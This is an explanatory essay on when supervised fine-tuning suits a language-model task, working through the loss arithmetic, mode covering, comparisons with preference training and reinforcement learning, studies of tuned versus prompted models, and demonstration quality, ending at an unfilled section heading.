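# When Supervised Fine-Tuning Is the Right Way to Train a Language Model

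## What supervised fine-tuning does to a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on example answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with the answer the model should give, and adjust the model until those answers become likely. Each pair is called a demonstration. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to make a model write in a fixed format, and to copy a large model's behavior into a smaller one.

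SFT is simple and often the first method people try. It works well when the task has a clear successful response, someone can write that response, and the model already has most of the ability. It works badly when people can tell which of two answers is better but cannot write the best one, or when success becomes clear only after a long chain of actions. Much of this follows from the loss that SFT minimises, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

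### Tokens, base models and demonstrations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" is more often split into "learn" and "-ing" than kept whole (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

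Models first learn these probabilities in pretraining, when developers train them to predict the next token across a huge body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). The resulting model is called a base model. The term can also mean any model that is about to be fine-tuned, whatever training it has already had.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter points out that, given a question about the capital of France, such a model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions often come in lists. In one of the chapter's exercises, readers fine-tune a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, on human-written answers and print its replies every 50 steps. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and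 stops.

The demonstrations can be simple. In a sample file from OpenAI, the prompts are questions about the weather in various cities, and each answer is a call to a weather function with the city filled in. OpenAI advises developers to start with 50 well-made examples and to rethink the task if those have no effect. For a general assistant, the RLHF Book suggests around a million prompts.

### The loss

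For each token of the demonstrated answer, the training software takes the probability that the model currently gives that token, takes the natural logarithm, and flips the sign. The sum over the answer is the SFT loss:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigns it probability 1, and adds a lot if that probability is near 0. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this with more demonstrations.

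Suppose the prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?", the demonstrated answer is "In November 1989", and each word is one token. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in real fine-tuning.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| November | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1989 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
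| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Before training, the model would produce this exact answer about one time in three. The middle token accounts for two thirds of the loss and most of the improvement.

Pretraining uses the same loss but different data and larger steps. The developers of OLMo 2, for example, set a peak learning rate for SFT thirty times smaller than for pretraining. Engineers also usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a model should learn to answer users and not to predict what they will ask. This convention may not be the best choice. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared different weightings on five models and three datasets, and got the best results by giving prompt tokens a low to moderate weight instead of none.

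### What the loss leaves out

Demonstrations are all positive examples. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one token lowers the others, but the demonstration doesn't show which of the others were bad. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write out the update, which lowers the raw score of each competing token in proportion to the probability that token already has. Suppose the demonstration continues "In" with "November", and the model gives "November" a probability of 0.5, "late" 0.4 and "October" 0.1. SFT pushes "late" down four times as hard as "October" because "late" was four times as likely, even though "In late 1989" is true and "In October 1989" is false. Other kinds of training do make particular outputs less likely, which *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes as widespread in training on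 preferences and rewards.

The model also trains only on the expert's prefixes. When it learns to predict "1989", the text before it is always the expert's "In November", never something the model wrote itself. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, and if it has begun "In October", no demonstration has shown it how to recover. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this mismatch as the main structural weakness of training on text from outside the model. Errors have little room to build up in three words, but over a long series of actions one error can lead to the next.

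Finally, the loss weights every token equally, whether or not it matters to success. Halving the probability of "In" from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the loss by 0.69, and so does halving the probability of "1989", although only the second change puts the date at risk. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives as one reason for not relying on SFT alone that the loss penalizes an invented fact no more severely than an odd choice of synonym.

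Although demonstrated tokens have equal weight, the model changes most where it gave them a low probability. The upward push on each token is 1 minus its current probability, so in the example "November" gets a push of 0.5 and "In" a push of only 0.1. A low-probability token may be exactly what the model needed to learn. But it may also be a mistake, or a quirk of the expert's style where the model's own wording was just as good. Li and colleagues argue that in those cases the strong correction can overwrite useful knowledge.

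Several groups have tried to fix this by reweighting the tokens. One method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, scales each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it, so surprising tokens have less effect on training. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, as a side effect, the model increasingly concentrates on answers it already favoured. Li and colleagues instead run ordinary SFT to the end and then adjust, token by token, how strongly the learned change applies. On three small Qwen models, their method beat Dynamic Fine-Tuning by between 1.9 and 6.1 points on average mathematics scores, so changing the standard recipe did help, at least in mathematics and at that size. But both methods rely on the model's own confidence, which is a poor substitute for knowing which tokens decide whether an answer is right.

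### Covering everything the experts do

There is another way to describe what SFT does, and it explains some behaviour that the token-by-token picture hides. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's distribution of answers lies from the experts':

KL(expert ‖ model) = average, over the experts' answers, of log [ p_expert(answer) / p_model(answer) ]

The logarithm of the ratio splits into the average SFT loss and a term that depends only on how varied the experts' answers are. Training the model cannot change the second term, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model, as Zeng and colleagues show.

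Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for assigning low probability to the experts' answers. The loss averages this penalty over the experts' answers only. It is large when the model leaves out something the experts do, but the model's own bad answers raise it only indirectly, by taking probability away from good ones.

A small calculation shows how lopsided this is. Suppose experts give answer A half the time and answer B half the time. One model gives A 98% of the time and B 2%, so it only gives answers an expert might give. Its divergence is 1.27. Another model gives A a quarter of the time, B a quarter of the time, and nonsense the other half. Its divergence is only 0.69, so it is the better model by this measure. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that the divergence goes to infinity as the model's probability for any part of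 the experts' behaviour goes to zero.

Researchers call this behaviour mode covering. It is desirable when all the demonstrations are good and their variety matters. If some are poor, fine-tuning trains the model to cover those as well, which Stiennon and colleagues also criticised. Swapping the expert and the model in the formula gives the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a model for producing what experts would not and allows it to settle on one good answer. But computing the reverse KL divergence requires averaging over the model's own answers, so a fixed set of demonstrations is no longer enough.

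Real datasets often contain only one answer to each prompt, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that exact wording a probability of 1. Developers stop training early to avoid this. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model built to run on a user's own device, describes making only about one pass through each dataset, partly to keep the model's answers varied.

### What the other methods need

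In preference training, a judge compares two or more candidate answers to each prompt, often written by the model itself, and marks the better one. Nobody has to write an ideal answer. A common approach is to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the judge's choice. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of the time. The scores then guide further training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Comparisons only show which answer is better relative to the others, so if all the candidates are bad, the data doesn't include a good answer.

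Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a way to score the model's answers. The score may come from running a program against tests, checking a final number, the outcome of a task in some environment, or a reward model trained on people's comparisons. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL therefore works on the mistakes the model actually makes, but it has nothing to reinforce if no attempt succeeds. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SFT can be written as a strange kind of RL in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns any reward. "In late 1989" and "In October 1989" would both score zero because neither matches the demonstration word for word.

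In June 2025 OpenAI published advice to developers on choosing among these methods. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) includes a table of what each is good and not good for, which in condensed form (and without a separate entry for images) comes to this:

| Method | Good for | Not good for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Bringing out knowledge the model already has; setting structure, tone or format; complex instructions; cutting cost, for instance by distilling into a smaller model | Adding wholly new knowledge; tasks where quality is subjective |
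| Preference training (DPO) | Matching subjective preferences such as politeness; refining answers with human ratings | Learning a completely new task; tasks where people have no clear preference |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Hard specialist tasks that need reasoning; improving a partial ability; tasks with measurable feedback | Tasks where the model starts with no skill; tasks with no clear signal of success |

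This is a vendor's advice and comes without experiments, but it states the main conditions briefly. In the SFT row, OpenAI assumes that the model already has the ability and that there is a right answer to copy. It doesn't recommend any of the three methods for teaching a model something from scratch. It lists tone under both SFT and DPO, possibly because some tones are easy to demonstrate, such as that of a formal letter, while others, such as charm, are easier to recognise than to write.

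### Where people still use it

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to its deprecations page, the company closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July it stopped taking new jobs from those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, which will be soon for most customers. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family for SFT, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both shut down on 14 January 2027. A GPT-4.1 model tuned on 6 January would therefore run for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

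SFT is still in everyday use. Anyone with suitable hardware can apply it to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the code for doing so with a Llama model. Model developers also use it, usually as one stage among several. The makers of Muse Glimmer begin with SFT on human and synthetic examples covering reasoning, code and tool use. They then have the model write its own answers while a stronger model supplies a target for each token, and finish with RL. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a much smaller model whose developers put short, carefully chosen rounds of SFT between runs of RL, using SFT to introduce particular capabilities and RL to sharpen them.

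## Tasks with a clear successful response

When people say that a task has a right answer, they may mean different things. The answer may be unique, meaning that only one answer is right, or a few nearly identical ones are. It may be checkable, meaning that some test can distinguish success from failure. Or it may be writable, meaning that someone can produce it. People tend to confuse these properties because many everyday tasks have all of them, but SFT does not depend on them equally.

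| Task | Unique? | Checkable? | Writable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the total off an invoice | Yes | Yes, by looking at the invoice | Yes |
| Translating a sentence | No, many translations are good | Partly: a bilingual reader can spot errors, but no test picks out the right version | Yes, by a translator |
| Solving a mathematics problem | The result is, the derivation isn't | The result easily, the derivation with more work | Only if someone can solve it |
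| Writing a condolence letter | No | No | Yes, though few writers would call their letter the best possible |

SFT needs a writable answer, since without a demonstration there is no loss to minimise.

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, and people can sometimes check an answer they can't produce. For example, anyone with a computer can test a proposed factorisation of a 600-digit number by multiplying the factors, but if nobody can find the factors, nobody can write the demonstration. RL can use such a check directly, provided some of the model's attempts pass it. Developers can also sample many attempts and fine-tune on the ones that pass, but this too works only if the model can already write the answer some of the time.

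The demonstration also has to include everything the model must write. A textbook that prints only final answers lets you check the model's answer to every problem, but it shows only the last line of each solution and omits the twenty lines of working that lead there.

A task can suit SFT even if it has several correct responses, but each demonstration then shows less of what counts as correct. An invoice has one correct total, so a single demonstration gives the only right answer. A sentence can have many good translations, and SFT on one of them makes the other good ones less likely along with the bad.

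OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives a rule of thumb that reflects this difference. If a tuned model doesn't follow its training data closely enough, OpenAI suggests one or two more epochs (complete passes through the data). This problem is more common in tasks with a single ideal completion, such as classification or extracting names from text. If the model's answers have become too similar, OpenAI suggests one or two fewer epochs, which is more common in tasks with many good completions. Extra epochs bring the model closer to the exact wording in the data, which is useful for extracting an invoice total but makes condolence letters too similar to one another.

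### When experts disagree

Suppose half of a company's clerks write dates day-first ("3 April 2026") and half month-first ("April 3, 2026"), and nothing in the prompt shows which clerk is writing. The two versions differ from the first token, so the model has to choose there. If it gives the day-first version probability q, its average loss on that choice is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that wrote day-first dates 90% of the time would have a loss of 1.20. More data and more training cannot bring the loss below ln 2. The best-fitting model switches between the formats at random, which no clerk does.

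Further disagreements make the problem worse. Suppose the clerks also split evenly over whether to put the currency symbol before or after the amount, and over whether to use a decimal point or a comma, with each choice independent of the others. The floor rises to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, and the model spreads its outputs evenly over eight combinations. Seven in eight outputs then break at least one part of the company's convention, whichever combination it wants.

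It helps if the clerks' habits are correlated. If everyone who writes day-first dates also puts the currency symbol after the amount and uses a comma, the model can use the date format it has just written to choose the rest of the style. The loss floor then falls back to ln 2, and half of the outputs follow one convention throughout while the other half follow the other.

Users can hide some disagreements between clerks by having the model always take the most likely token instead of sampling. If 60% of clerks prefer the company's choice on each of the three points, sampling produces all three of the company's choices only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while taking the most likely token produces them every time. This doesn't help when clerks are evenly split, because irrelevant details of the prompt can then tip the choice either way.

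OpenAI similarly warns developers that if several people label text for extraction and agree on only 70% of the snippets, a model trained on their labels will probably not do better than 70%. That is a fair expectation when people disagree because they follow different rules. Random mistakes do less harm because they vary, so the correct answer can still be the most likely one.

A house style guide removes the disagreement by requiring one of the acceptable answers. "3 April" and "April 3" are equally correct, but once the guide requires the first, every clerk writes it that way. The loss can then approach zero, and a short program can check the result. If the company needs both formats, the prompt can indicate which one to use, for instance by naming the London or New York office.

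The same approach works for larger tasks. A translation agency can fix its terminology and decide whether to address French readers as "tu" or "vous", which settles many points on which good translators differ. A bank could write a guide saying that letters to the families of customers who have died should include a sentence of condolence, the steps for closing the account and a named contact, with no advertising. The guide makes it fairly clear what a successful letter looks like, so SFT becomes a sensible way to teach the task. No guide could do this for a letter to a friend, because what makes such a letter good depends on the people involved.

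### One result, many derivations

A style guide helps less with mathematics, where solutions to the same problem can differ in method and length, and nobody may know in advance which approach is best. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) worked out when SFT on expert solutions, which they call verifier-free, falls behind verifier-based methods. These methods score the model's own attempts, either to train it by RL or to search for a good answer at inference time.

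Their measure of success rewards speed as well as correctness. The model has a budget of H tokens and earns nothing until it reaches the right answer, after which it earns 1 for each token left. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it earns about 800 if it reaches the answer after 200 tokens and about 300 if it takes 700.

Heterogeneity measures how much the choice of the next token affects this reward:

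σ² = sum over positions of the average variance of Q(text so far, next token)

Q is the reward still to come if an expert takes over after that token. The variance is taken over the tokens the model might choose at each position, and the average over the texts it might have written before that position. Suppose the model's first token is equally likely to select the 800-point route or the 300-point route, and later tokens don't affect the reward. Then Q is either 800 or 300, its variance is 250², and σ is 250. If the routes were equally fast, σ would be 0, however different their wording. A problem with many right answers can therefore have low heterogeneity, as long as the answers are equally efficient.

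Anti-concentration means that the model already does clearly better than its own average a reasonable share of the time. On every problem, an attempt must have at least some fixed probability of beating the model's mean reward by σ√κ, where κ measures how far the best expert allowed in the comparison departs from the model. In the example, the mean is 550. With κ = 0.5, an attempt has to earn about 727, and half of the attempts do. A model that found the fast route once in a million attempts would not meet the condition in any useful sense, because there would almost never be a good attempt for a verifier to reward.

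Setlur and colleagues prove that when heterogeneity is high, any method that learns from n expert solutions can fall short of the best expert by order H/√n, where H is the token budget. A simple verifier-based method that learns from n scored attempts falls short by at most order H/n, provided the model is anti-concentrated. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays roughly constant, so quadrupling the token budget doubles the gap between them.

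This result requires the reward described above, training data that grows in step with the budget, and an expert that stays close to the base model. The bound on copying is also a worst case. Every verifier-free method does this badly on some combination of expert and reward, but it may do much better on others. If the expert always gives the same solution to a given problem, heterogeneity is zero and the bound disappears, which is consistent with the theory of imitating deterministic experts. In the proof, an expert solution and a scored attempt each count as one item, although the solution usually contains more information and costs more to obtain.

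Setlur and colleagues then compared S1 with best-of-N. S1 is a reasoning model that another group had trained by SFT on reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Thinking model. Best-of-N samples N short answers and returns the one that a trained verifier scores highest. The answers were about 512 tokens long for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and 1,024 for AIME, a harder school competition. For the same total number of tokens, best-of-N did better than S1. This result supports using a verifier, but it doesn't compare SFT with RL directly, because best-of-N uses the verifier to choose among answers, not to retrain the model that writes them. Setlur and colleagues did run RL on a small artificial problem, but found that it required too much compute for the long token budgets in the mathematics experiments.

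In their experiments with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N used tokens about eight times as efficiently as SFT on the MATH benchmark as a whole. But copying was enough on problems with low heterogeneity, where SFT beat best-of-N. On the most heterogeneous problems, SFT mostly memorised its training solutions.

The demonstrations in this experiment were unusually hard to copy. Each one consisted of a random number of wrong attempts followed by a correct solution, so their lengths varied by design. Cleaner demonstrations might have narrowed the overall gap. But the change from easy to hard problems supports the main idea that SFT does well unless solutions differ in ways that matter.

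### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

In classification and extraction, the answer is often a label or a few words, so good answers can't differ much. If the argument so far is right, SFT should do well on these tasks, perhaps well enough for a small tuned model to compete with a much larger prompted one.

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested this on relation extraction. The model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list, such as "educatedAt" for a person and the school they went to. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned five models, from 360 million to 3 billion parameters, on three data mixtures with two prompt styles. They tested the resulting 30 versions on nine benchmarks, seven of general text and two of biography and fiction. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's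 answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | General text | Biography and fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, tuned on general text | 0.828 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, tuned on both | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| RoBERTa, 0.125 billion parameters, tuned on each benchmark | 0.826 | 0.796 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.693 | 0.578 |
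| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.662 | 0.530 |

The prompted models had a list of the allowed labels but no examples, and they ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning. The small Qwen model had two examples in its prompt. The examples explain little of the gap, since a Llama model that the researchers tuned and tested without them still scored 0.821 on general text. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small differences at the top of the table could be due to chance, but a lead of 13 points or more over the prompted models is too large for that.

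RoBERTa, an older kind of model that picks a label instead of generating text, did about as well as the others, so the advantage seems to come from training on the task's labels. In the CoNLL04 benchmark, the types of the two names fully determine the relation between them, so a lookup table scores 1.000. The tuned models learned this rule from the labels and scored above 0.99, while GPT-5.4, which wasn't given the rule, scored 0.926.

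On the fiction benchmark, the tuned models' lead may partly reflect skill at predicting which labels GPT-4o would choose. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's labels and used 90 that were not on the official list. Counting only the official labels raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.32 to 0.44, while the best tuned model in that comparison scored 0.76.

Fine-tuning doesn't always outperform prompting. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025) compared five prompted models with a fine-tuned BERT, another older classifier, on three tasks involving written software requirements: separating functional requirements from the rest, sorting the rest into ten types, and picking out those about security. The best prompted models matched or beat BERT, but they needed examples to do so. The best score on the functional task was 0.73 with no examples and 0.92 with five, and on the security task examples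 raised it from 0.73 to 0.87.

This is weaker evidence than the relation-extraction study. The datasets had 625 and 510 items, of which the researchers kept a tenth for testing. One of the ten types had only ten items, so an error on its one test item could lower the score, which averages over types, by about a tenth. The researchers also tried dozens of combinations of model and prompt on the test items, then compared the best of them with BERT on the same items, which favours prompting. Still, fine-tuning plausibly had little to add, because the labels were ordinary concepts such as "security" and "usability", which a large model would already have learned, and BERT had only about 500 examples or fewer to train on.

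*Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* found a similar result with older models. Fine-tuning Llama 2 did not improve on prompting it, and a clinical version of BERT needed 420 labelled notes to outperform the prompted Llama 2.

Examples in the prompt narrow the gap on harder tasks too. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, GPT-5 scored 11% at assigning billing codes to radiology reports with instructions alone and 58% with examples, while a group of five fine-tuned models scored 70%. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples came within 4 points of a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters on two datasets. A fair test of whether SFT is worthwhile should therefore give the prompted model some examples.

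In the broadest comparison, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the methods of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Given only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. On the 38 test sets where the published method had been trained on the paper's own labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so these proportions may not hold for classification in general.

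Jev most often fell short because the annotators followed a convention that the label's name did not reveal. Šuppa and Kopčan gave this as the cause in 18 of 34 cases. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups as well as for direct calls to violence. Jev applied the label literally and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators assigned it to 150. A model trained on the annotators' decisions can learn such a convention.

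Other studies fit this explanation. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved on the prompted base model by 8.7 points on broad categories, but by 29.2 points on keeping to a fixed scheme of 51 subcategories. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) reports a 16-point gain from fine-tuning GPT to sort survey answers. Most of that gain came in the categories for answers with no real content, where human coders probably need a rule to decide what belongs.

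Writing the rule into the prompt recovers only part of the difference. Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences stating the conventions to Jev's questions and gained 2.5 points on average. A fuller search, which used labelled examples to rewrite the questions and combine Jev's answers, gained 14.4 points. Examples can convey distinctions that are hard to put into a sentence, so there is a reason to keep collecting demonstrations even when a written guide exists.

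With 500 labelled training examples and a separate set for choosing between versions, the search closed a median of 72% of the gap between plain prompting and the published methods. Fine-tuning older classifiers closed 59%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, closed 97%. This used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The search cost about $1.66 and took 11 minutes, while the LoRA training took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor. Fine-tuning the language model was the most accurate option, but the difference won't matter to every user.

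Having a single right answer does not make a task suitable for fine-tuning if the model lacks the knowledge to find that answer. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* reports that a specialised fine-tuned system scored 0.91 at finding disease names in text, against 0.60 for a prompted GPT-4. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 0.72 and the best fine-tuned system 0.42. Each question had one correct option, but choosing it took medical knowledge that the smaller fine-tuned systems lacked.

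It can be hard to predict which tasks will benefit from fine-tuning. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were used in their ordinary sense. Jev matched the published method on some tasks that had detailed annotation guidelines and fell short on many that had none. Šuppa and Kopčan recommend trying a prompt first, which cost them about five cents per thousand items.

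## What makes an expert's answer a good one to train on

A correct answer can be a bad demonstration if the expert used knowledge or context that the model lacks, because the model can then reproduce the answer only by guessing. The best answer to train on therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

Suppose a doctor sees patients who have hurt a wrist in a fall. She looks at each scan and writes either "The wrist is broken" or "The wrist is not broken". The hospital fine-tunes a model on her diagnoses, but the prompts contain only the nurse's notes. Among patients with a certain set of notes, 30% have a fracture. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the doctor's answers averaged over the scans she might have seen:

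p(answer | notes) = sum over scans of p(scan | notes) × p(answer | notes, scan)

The model therefore writes "broken" 30% of the time, whether or not the wrist is broken. It is right in 58% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), whereas always writing "not broken" would be right in 70%. If the hospital has the model always pick the most likely token, the model always writes "not broken" and misses every fracture.

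The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this argument about behaviour cloning, the name in robotics for supervised training on an expert's actions. Sampling from the sum above is the same as guessing what the scan showed and then writing as confidently as if one had seen it. The essay also warns that nothing in the answer reveals that information was missing.

A style guide helped with the clerks' date formats, but it can't help here, because doctors who see the scan may all agree already. The best response to the notes alone would be to ask for a scan, but the doctor already had one, so she never asks for it in the demonstrations. The hospital could add the radiologist's report to the prompt, or have the doctor write from the notes alone. In the second case she might write "Possible fracture, needs a scan", which is the ideal answer for a model that has only the notes, though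 it would be a poor one from someone who had the scan.

A model can also be better at a task than the people it copies. If it is better at mental arithmetic, for example, it will learn to use a calculator as often as they do, including when it doesn't need one.

### Facts the model never learned

The doctor's model lacked something that could have been in the prompt, but a model can also lack facts that it would have had to learn in pretraining. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk that demonstrations containing such facts teach a model to make things up. The Decoder reported that one of his examples was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Training on the answer, *Solo*, teaches a model to give answers it has learned if it already learned the title, but to answer anyway if it didn't. People who write demonstrations usually can't tell which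 facts the model has learned. Schulman predicted the same problem when a stronger model writes the data, because it has learned more than the model that copies it.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using crowd-written answers to general questions. They split each answer into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and sampled two replies to each question from the base model. They counted a claim as known if the replies recovered it often enough. About 79% of the factual claims in the training answers counted as known.

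They then built three training sets with the same prompts and varied how many of the factual claims in the answers were known. Afterwards they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and had another model check the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Correct share of claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
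| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This supports Schulman's view. Each training set contained 302 refusals, but the model learned to refuse often only when the other training answers contained no facts that were new to it. Training answers in which half the facts were new to the model did about as much harm as answers in which all of them were. However, the most cautious model also gave the fewest correct facts. In the main experiment, where Becker and colleagues removed claims that were new to the model from the original answers, the resulting model also refused more questions it should have answered.

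Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation, that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar things. They taught a model the locations of invented places, for example that "Bergadena" is in Greece, and measured how many real places it then got wrong. A million names that resembled real ones reduced accuracy by up to 39 percentage points, while a million random identifiers reduced it by at most 4. The form of the names shouldn't have mattered if the harm came from learning to answer without knowing.

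The two results are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument was largely about questions the model never knew the answer to, and the Kaplan experiment doesn't measure those.

### Coverage, consistency and correctness

Demonstrations also need to cover the inputs the model will receive. OpenAI recommends making prompts as realistic as possible, for instance by taking them from past records or logs. A random sample can still miss rare cases. If one invoice in 200 is a credit note, a sample of 50 invoices has a 78% chance of containing none, so a developer who cares about credit notes has to add some deliberately. The same applies to invoices with no total, where the right response is to leave the field empty. Schulman likewise wanted demonstrations to include answers that express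 uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake.

The answers should be correct and follow the same rules throughout. Published data is often both wrong and inconsistent. Goh and Mueller (March 2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, examined public datasets for structured output, in which a model fills named fields according to a schema (a formal description of the fields and their types). They found major errors in the reference answers of every dataset they reviewed. One gave the date of an examination as someone's date of birth. Another classed Louisiana as a political entity but Texas as a location. A third gave 31 December 2014 as the end of a five-year lease that began on 1 January 2009.

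Goh and Mueller give examples but no overall error rate, and they work for Cleanlab, which developed the error detector that their paper presents. The datasets were also meant for testing models, but developers could easily train on similar data. Long records are hard to get entirely right. One of the datasets has 56 fields, and a clerk who fills each field correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would make at least one mistake in 43% of the records.

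Scattered mistakes like these tend to average out over many examples, as the last section explained, but systematic ones don't. If annotators regularly record examination dates as birth dates, the model learns to do the same. The usual test, which OpenAI suggests, is to evaluate the model on a part of the training data that was set aside. This may not reveal the problem, because that part contains the same mistakes, so a model that copies them scores better than one that gets the dates right. To find them, someone has to check a sample of the reference answers against the original documents.

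### How many examples

OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts as few as 10 examples, and the company reports improvements with 50 to 100. So few examples can be enough when they all teach the same thing. Fifty calls to a weather function, for example, all show one format, and a model that can already write function calls only has to learn which format to use.

This also explains OpenAI's advice to rethink the task or the prompt if 50 good examples change nothing. The model may lack the ability, the prompt may omit what the expert relied on, or the answers may contradict one another. More examples of the same kind would not fix the last two problems. If 50 examples do help, OpenAI suggests adding more and measuring again.

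Difficult skills take far more data. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematical reasoning written by a larger model. After 400,000 prompts, it scored 60% on AIME 2024. Beyond the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

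A larger dataset doesn't fix a mismatch in knowledge. Becker and colleagues also trained their model on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection. The resulting model scored higher on general tests than the one trained on the crowd-written answers (an average of 74.2, compared with 69.8), but a smaller share of the claims in its biographies was correct (34.4%, compared with 36.0%).

### Expert answers and corrected drafts

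An expert writing from scratch can supply something the model would never have produced. This is the main reason to pay for expert answers, but it is also how facts the model doesn't know get into the training data. Expert time is expensive, and the expert's skill limits how good the answers can be.

Having an expert correct the model's own draft may reduce the mismatch, because the draft starts from what the model can already say. In the closest experiment, Becker and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker instead of an expert. They sampled a long draft from the base model, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o mini write a new answer from the claims that passed.

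After training on uncorrected drafts, 34.0% of the claims in the model's biographies were correct, slightly below the 36.0% after training on human-written answers. Correcting the drafts raised this to 42.3%. The answers were still limited by the drafts, because the checker removed false claims but didn't add missing ones. The model trained on corrected drafts made fewer correct claims, 3,663 compared with 5,061 after training on the human-written answers. An expert could fill such gaps, but the added facts might again be ones the model doesn't know. A human reviewer may also miss a plausible mistake in a fluent draft.

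### Answers from a stronger model

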